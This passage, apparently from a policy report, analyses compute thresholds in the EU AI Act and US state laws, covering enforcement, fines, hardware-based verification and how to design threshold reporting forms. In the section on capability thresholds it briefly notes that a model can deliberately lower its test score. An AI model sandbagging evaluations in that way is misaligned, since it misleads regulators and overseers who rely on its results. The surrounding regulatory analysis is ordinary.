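The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, as well as contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward, because the organizations with the most experience testing advanced models often gained it by working with developers.

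Experts must keep the provider's secrets and maintain suitable security. The provider may have to turn off logging of what the Commission does with the model. The provider gives up some control over its most valuable information, but the information goes to a small group legally required to keep it confidential.

### Penalties for a wrong answer

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* caps the fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent cap applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

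A provider can be fined for negligence, so a careless mistake is enough. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent, so an estimate that later proves 20 percent too low should not in itself be a breach. But a provider that never asked its data team about synthetic data would have a weaker defense, even if its error were the same size.

The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. The provider has at least 21 days to respond and may submit up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

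The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period. If a provider gives an incorrect answer on 1 March 2027 and the Commission requests more information about it on 1 March 2030, the deadline moves from 2032 to 2035. Further steps could extend the deadline to 2037, or later if there is a court case. A provider should therefore keep its logs and mapping for at least ten years, much longer than an engineering team would normally need them.

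### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The Commission's pages on its powers do not give a date. The 29 August date cannot be right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Borak (2026) also reported the requests that day in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

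Monday 24 August fits both reports. The other date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) says she published it the following weekend.

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

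None of these accounts mentions training compute. Borak reports that companies had to explain how they train their models, which could include compute but more likely refers to training data. The European Commission may have had less need to ask about compute because notifications already include an estimate. In a note on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says that it had been receiving information from providers since 2025 and that it still prefers to start with informal technical discussions.

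It is unclear whether ignoring the first letter could lead directly to a fine. Article 101 permits a fine when a provider fails to comply with an information request. But Euractiv reports that the Commission would first send a second request, and Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information".

On 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The article points out that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named two companies that had received requests.

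The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would help it verify capability findings, but testing a finished model reveals little about how much compute its training used. Checking compute records takes people who understand training systems, and the AI Office has a small staff. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

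### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Independent auditors could do some of this work. But the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 cover only large frontier developers, so a company that mistakenly counts itself below the compute threshold will see no need to hire an auditor who could catch the mistake.

Developers have also promised to admit outsiders. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but neither promise creates a legal duty.

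METR's review of Anthropic covered unreleased models, which gives an idea of what inside access can add. Embedded evaluators could improve compute reports too, especially if they saw the mapping before training and could check that the data team was recording discarded samples. They would need access to job logs and data records as well as the models.

### Measuring compute in the hardware

Some researchers want to build verification into the chips so that regulators need not rely on a developer's records. Ansari's review describes 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI computing through hardware and its supply chain, and rates how close each one is to use. The ratings come from published research, not from new tests, and where sources disagreed Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Those most relevant to compute reports are:

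| Mechanism | What it shows | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips and hours used | Available now |
| Power monitoring | Large, sustained electricity use | Available for rough detection |
| Physical inspection | Which equipment is at a site | Available now |
| Chip register | Who owns each advanced chip | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Operations each chip performs | Needs research and development |
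| Secure hardware that certifies a job | Properties of the job, without its code or data | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | That a declared process produced a particular model | Needs research and development |

On-chip metering comes closest to measuring the quantity the laws specify. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but the company designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them suitable for domestic regulation when companies cooperate and recommends a more secure design for international agreements.

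The security hardware might need few extra transistors. One proposal would add 10,000 security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 per block is enough once engineers add protection against tampering. Another design would pass all of a chip's communications through a separate processor, and nobody has published how much that would slow training.

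Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, and regulators would need other checks until then.

For proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model during training and record which data it used at each step. A verifier could then rerun selected parts of the training and check that they changed the model in the same way. Repeating 1 percent of a 10^25 FLOP run would take 10^23 FLOP, or about three days on 1,000 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation. A government could afford that, but the verifier would handle the model's parameters and training data, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets.

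One reply to the secrecy objection is to run the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Another is to use secure hardware that certifies a fact about a job, such as its total compute, without revealing the code or data. In April 2026, Ansari reported that such protection on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, while large training runs use thousands. Ansari also expects privacy and verification to remain in conflict, because withholding information from a regulator limits what it can confirm.

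Governments may also object to hardware controls, especially if a foreign authority could disable their chips. One proposal is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. The objection is weaker for compute reporting, because a meter only has to count operations, not disable chips. Its readings would still reveal how much computing a company or country does, so access to them would need strict limits.

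Even with a perfect meter, a checker would need the developer's mapping to work out the legal total, because the meter would also count evaluations, failed experiments and recomputed activations, which the EU excludes. If the software repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, the meter would show 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a run with a legal total of 9 × 10^24.

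## Designing threshold categories that developers can report against

Many reporting errors start with the rule-writer's choices about what to classify, what to measure, where to set the threshold, how to update it, and how to handle cases that do not fit. A well-designed form can prevent some of the remaining errors.

### Model, developer or activity

The EU classifies individual models, so duties such as testing apply to the particular models that have dangerous capabilities. But developers must first decide where one model ends and another begins, then divide shared compute between them. Erben and colleagues expect these boundaries to blur further as developers train continuously and build new models from parts of old ones.

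The American states classify developers, although a developer's status still depends on having trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. This approach can cover models that a company never sells. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, a large frontier developer must send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. However, officials cannot tell from a company's status which of its models is dangerous.

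A third option is to classify an activity, such as operating a large cluster, as President Biden's order did before it was revoked. Activities match company records best, because cluster logs already record the GPU-hours used. But they are a poor guide to danger, because total compute doesn't distinguish ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each from one trained with 10^26.

An activity total could still trigger a short annual return, in which a company states how much compute it used for training and data generation and how much went to its largest model. None of the four laws requires such a return, but it would help American officials notice a developer that had wrongly placed itself below the threshold.

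### Compute as a first filter

The usual defense of compute thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and give it a limited job:

1. A developer whose model passes the threshold notifies the regulator, tests the model and assesses its risks.
2. The results determine which safeguards the model needs.
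3. If the developer took precautions before the results were available, it can drop those that prove unnecessary.

They compare compute with other measures, including these two:

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |

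The "high" rating for ease of measuring compute now looks generous, since one model can have four defensible compute totals. But the ratings in the last column are hard to dispute.

If a harmless model exceeds the threshold of a first filter, second-stage tests can clear it, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never reach those tests. Any first filter therefore needs either a low threshold or another way to bring in the models it misses.

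### Does compute track risk?

Hooker's 2024 paper *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* is the best-known critique. As Erben and colleagues summarize it, Hooker argues that small models often outperform larger ones, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification, and that fixed thresholds quickly become obsolete. She also objects that training compute doesn't account for data quality and better methods, which often drive capability.

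Heim and Koessler reply that the critique overlooks the limited function a threshold can serve. Erben and colleagues concede several of its points but rely on the Commission's power to designate smaller models. This power answers the objection only if the Commission can find them.

Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next piece of text. Compute is also weakly related to average performance over many tasks, but Erben and colleagues say it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. A regulator can therefore use compute to find the models likely to be most capable overall, but not to tell which of them could help someone make a chemical weapon.

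In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much, and never more than about 14 percent in the large models that they knew of. Later developments favored Hooker on this point. Reinforcement learning took a larger share in models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so a law that followed Heim and Koessler's advice would have left out a growing part of training compute.

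Some estimates suggest that improvements after pre-training could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. OpenAI's o1 is a likely example. Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would fail if developers mostly improved existing models in this way, though they saw no sign of it at the time. Compute remains useful as a first filter, but the case for using it alone is weaker than it was in 2024.

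### Spending and revenue

A spending threshold is easy for legislators to understand, but the law would have to specify which costs count, just as a compute law has to specify which operations count. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. At the same price per operation, 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, yet the supporting statement for California's bill associated that threshold with spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The higher figure may include costs beyond chip time, such as salaries and failed experiments.

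A fixed spending threshold also corresponds to more compute as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, as Erben and colleagues estimate, then $7 million buys 10^25 FLOP in the first year and about 1.8 × 10^25 two years later. A company would also still have to divide the cost of shared clusters and datasets among its models.

A revenue threshold avoids most of these difficulties and spares small companies the cost of longer reports. But revenue measures a company's ability to comply, not the danger of its models. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and have almost no revenue. California would require it to publish only the shorter transparency report, because it would not be a large frontier developer.

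Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while narrowing the bill in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company's additional duties can begin up to a year after it crosses the threshold. Revenue is a reasonably good basis for deciding how much a covered developer must do, but a poor one for deciding which developers to cover.

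### Direct capability thresholds

A capability threshold is closer to what legislators care about. It could cover a distilled model that used little compute, and it would not need adjusting whenever training methods improved. Developers would also have less reason to argue over whether discarded synthetic data counts.

Under a capability threshold, a developer would argue over the tests. The result can depend on the harness, the prompts and how evaluators treat cheating, and a developer or a model can deliberately lower the score. Heim and Koessler add that proving a model lacks a capability is particularly hard.

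Erben and colleagues suggest combining several benchmarks into one score with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main pattern shared by a set of results. A combined score is harder to manipulate than a single test, but it could hide a dangerous specialty, because a model that excels at finding software flaws might have an ordinary overall score. Capability thresholds are therefore more useful after the first filter, with separate results for each type of danger.

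### Effective compute

Effective compute tries to correct the compute figure for better training methods. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods:

effective compute = actual compute × improvement in efficiency since a reference date

Whether a model exceeds an effective compute threshold can depend on which performance measure the regulator chooses. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold is 10^25. If the training methods are four times as efficient as those of 2023 by one measure, the model's effective compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. But if they are only 1.5 times as efficient when judged by programming tests, its effective compute is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

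Heim and Koessler found no agreement on that choice, or on when in a model's development to measure performance. Outsiders would also need confidential information about training methods to check the figure. Heim and Koessler think effective compute could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but advise against using it in regulation for now. Companies can use it internally, for example to decide when a model has improved enough to need new safety tests.

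### The dispute over 10^25

When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially passed 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates put a few others above it. They described models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as frontier models. At that time, the EU threshold covered roughly the models its drafters intended it to cover.

A year later, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their study is outside advice, not the Commission's position.

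One forecast of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP is very uncertain. Its intervals for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models overall, though these two extremes may be from different dates. The totals are cumulative, so they include older models.

Regulatory capacity is the main argument for a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. That would be more than one person per model if the threshold covered 25 models, but only one for about every 56 if it covered 2,007.

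The higher number now looks unlikely. In an April 2026 article for the regulatory news service MLex, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission's rule that all versions from one pre-training run are a single model should also reduce the count. But the Commission has not published a list, so nobody outside it can check the forecast.

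Improvements in algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach takes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. A fixed threshold would not cover new models that have the capabilities that once justified it.

The two arguments serve different goals. A regulator that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of capability has to lower the line as methods improve. One that wants to cover only the leading models has to raise it as they grow:

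| Goal | Starting line | Line after two years | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a fixed capability | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Methods become three times as efficient each year |
| Cover the leading models | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | The compute of leading models grows fourfold each year |

After two years, the thresholds differ by a factor of 144. The AI Act's wording favors the second goal because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler also read it this way and conclude that the compute threshold should move with the frontier.

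The Commission can impose duties on more providers than its officials have time to examine. It could keep the threshold at 10^25, require every provider above it to assess its model's risks, and send its own evaluators only to the top 20. Raising the threshold would free providers between 10^25 and 10^26 from those duties, though they would still have to document their models. That would be worthwhile only if the burden of the duties outweighs the reduction in risk, and a shortage of officials is little evidence that it does.

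A threshold of 10^26 would match the American figure, but companies would still need to calculate training compute in two ways, because the EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data and US states may not.

The Commission has not announced a decision on updating the compute threshold. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note, seen by MLex, listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

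The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act mainly gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says they did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as amended on 27 July, still gives the compute threshold as 10^25 FLOP. No later act changing the figure was known by early December, though one could be in preparation.

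### How to update a threshold

Any new threshold will also become outdated. If the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months. A threshold raised to 10^26 in mid-2025 would by early 2027 be about as far below the leading models as 10^25 was in mid-2025. How the threshold is updated may therefore matter more than its next value.

Erben and colleagues compare three methods:

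| Method | Best case for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run | The line keeps up with the industry automatically | A company could influence the line through what it discloses |
| Review at fixed intervals | Officials can consult experts and weigh new evidence | Developers may time their training around reviews, and a breakthrough may come between them |
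| Continuous assessment by a permanent body | Officials build expertise and can respond quickly | Companies cannot easily predict changes |

Suppose a formula sets the threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a company then announces a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and a rival's model trained with 10^26 falls below it, although nothing about that model has changed. The regulator would also have to decide whether to trust the announcement, so the formula doesn't make the process fully automatic.

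The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its main text leans toward continuous assessment. The two are compatible if officials monitor developments continuously but normally change the threshold on fixed dates. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds. Training often takes two to six months, and the range would let a developer see whether the threshold was likely to change before its model was finished. An emergency procedure could deal with sudden advances.

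The law also has to specify who can change the threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Reasons can include algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the inclusion of hardware efficiency may rest on a misunderstanding. Cheaper computing lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP, but it does not make a model trained with that much compute more dangerous. It can justify raising the threshold to limit the number of companies covered, but not lowering it to catch more capable models.

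California chose a slower procedure for updating its definition of a covered developer. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legislators removed this power and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations. This keeps control with elected legislators and gives companies more warning. But a threshold that only a new statute can change could easily fall a year or more behind, long enough for the training compute of leading models to grow at least fourfold.

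Whoever changes the threshold should also say which models the new figure covers. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover efficient new models would also cover weaker old ones that used the same amount of compute. Erben and colleagues mention one remedy, a condition based on when the developer built the model. That would make the rule more accurate, but developers would have to establish another date.

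### Cases that do not fit

Any general threshold will misclassify some models. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a provider can contest the classification of one above it. These provisions make classification more accurate, but a company cannot know in advance how officials will apply them. A rigid threshold is more predictable, which is the best argument for the states' approach.

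California has a weak substitute for designation. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. These reports could alert officials to a dangerous small model, but only after an incident.

Compute thresholds work especially badly for specialized biological models. Heim and Koessler say that tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to include them would cover many more laboratories, and there is little evidence that compute predicts what these tools can do. Biden's order had a separate compute threshold for biological models, but a model's data and purpose may be better criteria.

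Some models become much more capable when they use more computation to answer each question. Erben and colleagues would exclude that computation from the training threshold because it usually happens after the developer has released the model. This keeps the reported total stable, but a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could match the most capable models if it used enough computation per answer. The European Commission could designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but its developer would have no duties under the state laws.

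### Six features of a better form

Even a good category produces bad reports if the form has no place for what the developer knows. Six features would reduce the mismatch:

| Feature | Error it removes | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything unless the rule exempts it | Omitting work that nobody thought to list | More records, and totals that include some unimportant work | In use in the EU's non-binding guidelines |
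| Worked examples | Different totals from careful readers of the same rule | Examples become outdated, and developers may copy their assumptions | Some in the EU guidelines; more difficult examples are an inference |
| Raw quantities as well as the total | Hidden omissions, wrong parameter counts and mistakes in units | Exposure of trade secrets | Proposed in similar form by Erben and colleagues; the EU can already request much of this |
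| A field for "does not fit, because" | Forcing an item into the nearest class or leaving a blank | Officials have to read and compare the explanations | Inference |
| A published table linking company levels to legal categories | Treating a company's level as a legal finding | Frequent revision | Inference |
| Dated definitions | Mistaking a change of definition for a change in the models | Several versions in use at once | Partly in force |

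"Inference" means that the idea follows from the errors described earlier in this account, and no regulator has tested it for AI reports.

Whether a rule counts training compute by default affects how developers report new kinds of training before regulators update the rule. Suppose developers invent a new training stage that takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Under a closed list of included work, they would leave that compute out until someone amended the list, whereas under a count-by-default rule they would include it until someone exempted it.

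Erben and colleagues also call their approach inclusive by default, but the test in their annex counts only two listed kinds of work. The Commission's broader wording therefore better suits a rule-writer who wants to count work by default.

Worked examples are most useful where careful readers disagree, such as a student model whose parent is never released outside the company, or test outputs that later become training data. Each example should include the calculation, the reason for including or excluding each item, and a warning that readers should replace any assumed figures, such as the Commission's 50 percent utilisation, with their own.

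**Raw quantities.** An official with the number of tokens, active parameters and GPU-hours can repeat the calculation. For the hypothetical model with four totals, the form might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | EU cumulative total, guidelines of 18 July 2025 |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Active parameters | 100 billion |
| Tokens used for training | 12 trillion in pre-training, 2 trillion in reinforcement learning |
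| Tokens generated in reinforcement learning | 4 trillion |
| Private synthetic data | 5 trillion tokens from a model with 200 billion active parameters; 1 trillion kept |
| GPU-hours | 5.8 million for training, 7.8 million for generating text |
| Does not fit, because | The guidelines do not say whether running a reward model counts; including it would add 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

The GPU-hours are based on H100 chips running at an assumed 40 percent utilisation for training and 10 percent for generating text. An official who saw only the combined 13.6 million hours and assumed 40 percent throughout would estimate about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 75 percent too high.

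The official can also use the raw quantities to recalculate the total if the rule changes, and compare it with totals reported under the new rule. For example, if the Commission stopped counting synthetic data generation, the official could calculate the new total of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, without the provider having to search through old records.

Developers will object that the size of a model and its training data are commercially sensitive. The regulator can keep these figures confidential and publish only the total training compute or the model's class. It should also ask for averages instead of complete chip logs. Erben and colleagues note that hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes, so logs for individual chips would be very cumbersome.

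In the "Does not fit, because" field, the developer should name the item, give its size, state how they treated it, and say whether another treatment would change the model's class. In the example, treating the reward model differently would not change the class, so an official could move on. If it would take the total past a threshold, the official would know to ask about it.

The answers would also help the rule-writer. If eight of twelve developers cannot place the same kind of training, the category probably needs changing, while a single unusual answer may only mean that one developer misunderstood. Some developers might use the field to excuse convenient choices, but a stated excuse is easier to challenge than an omission. In California, a written explanation could protect an honest developer, because the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable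 statements made in good faith.

A table linking companies' capability levels to legal categories would have to allow entries other than "yes" and "no". For OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, for example, the EU entry could be "cyber offence" and the California entry could be "depends on human oversight".

Each developer could draft and explain a table row that translates its own capability levels into the regulator's categories, and the regulator could check the rows and publish them together. Companies would then have less freedom to choose a flattering translation for each filing. The regulator should state that publication does not mean it approves of a company's levels, and should remove rows that refer to an old framework.

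**Dated definitions.** The AI Act Service Desk already dates the version of the law it displays and marks new and amended passages. In California, a large frontier developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither practice dates the individual figures and findings that developers report.

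Developers should report each compute total and capability finding with the date of the definition they used. When a definition of compute changes, the regulator could recalculate earlier totals from the raw quantities. Reassessing capability might require expensive new tests, so the regulator could ask a company to reassess only its most capable model.
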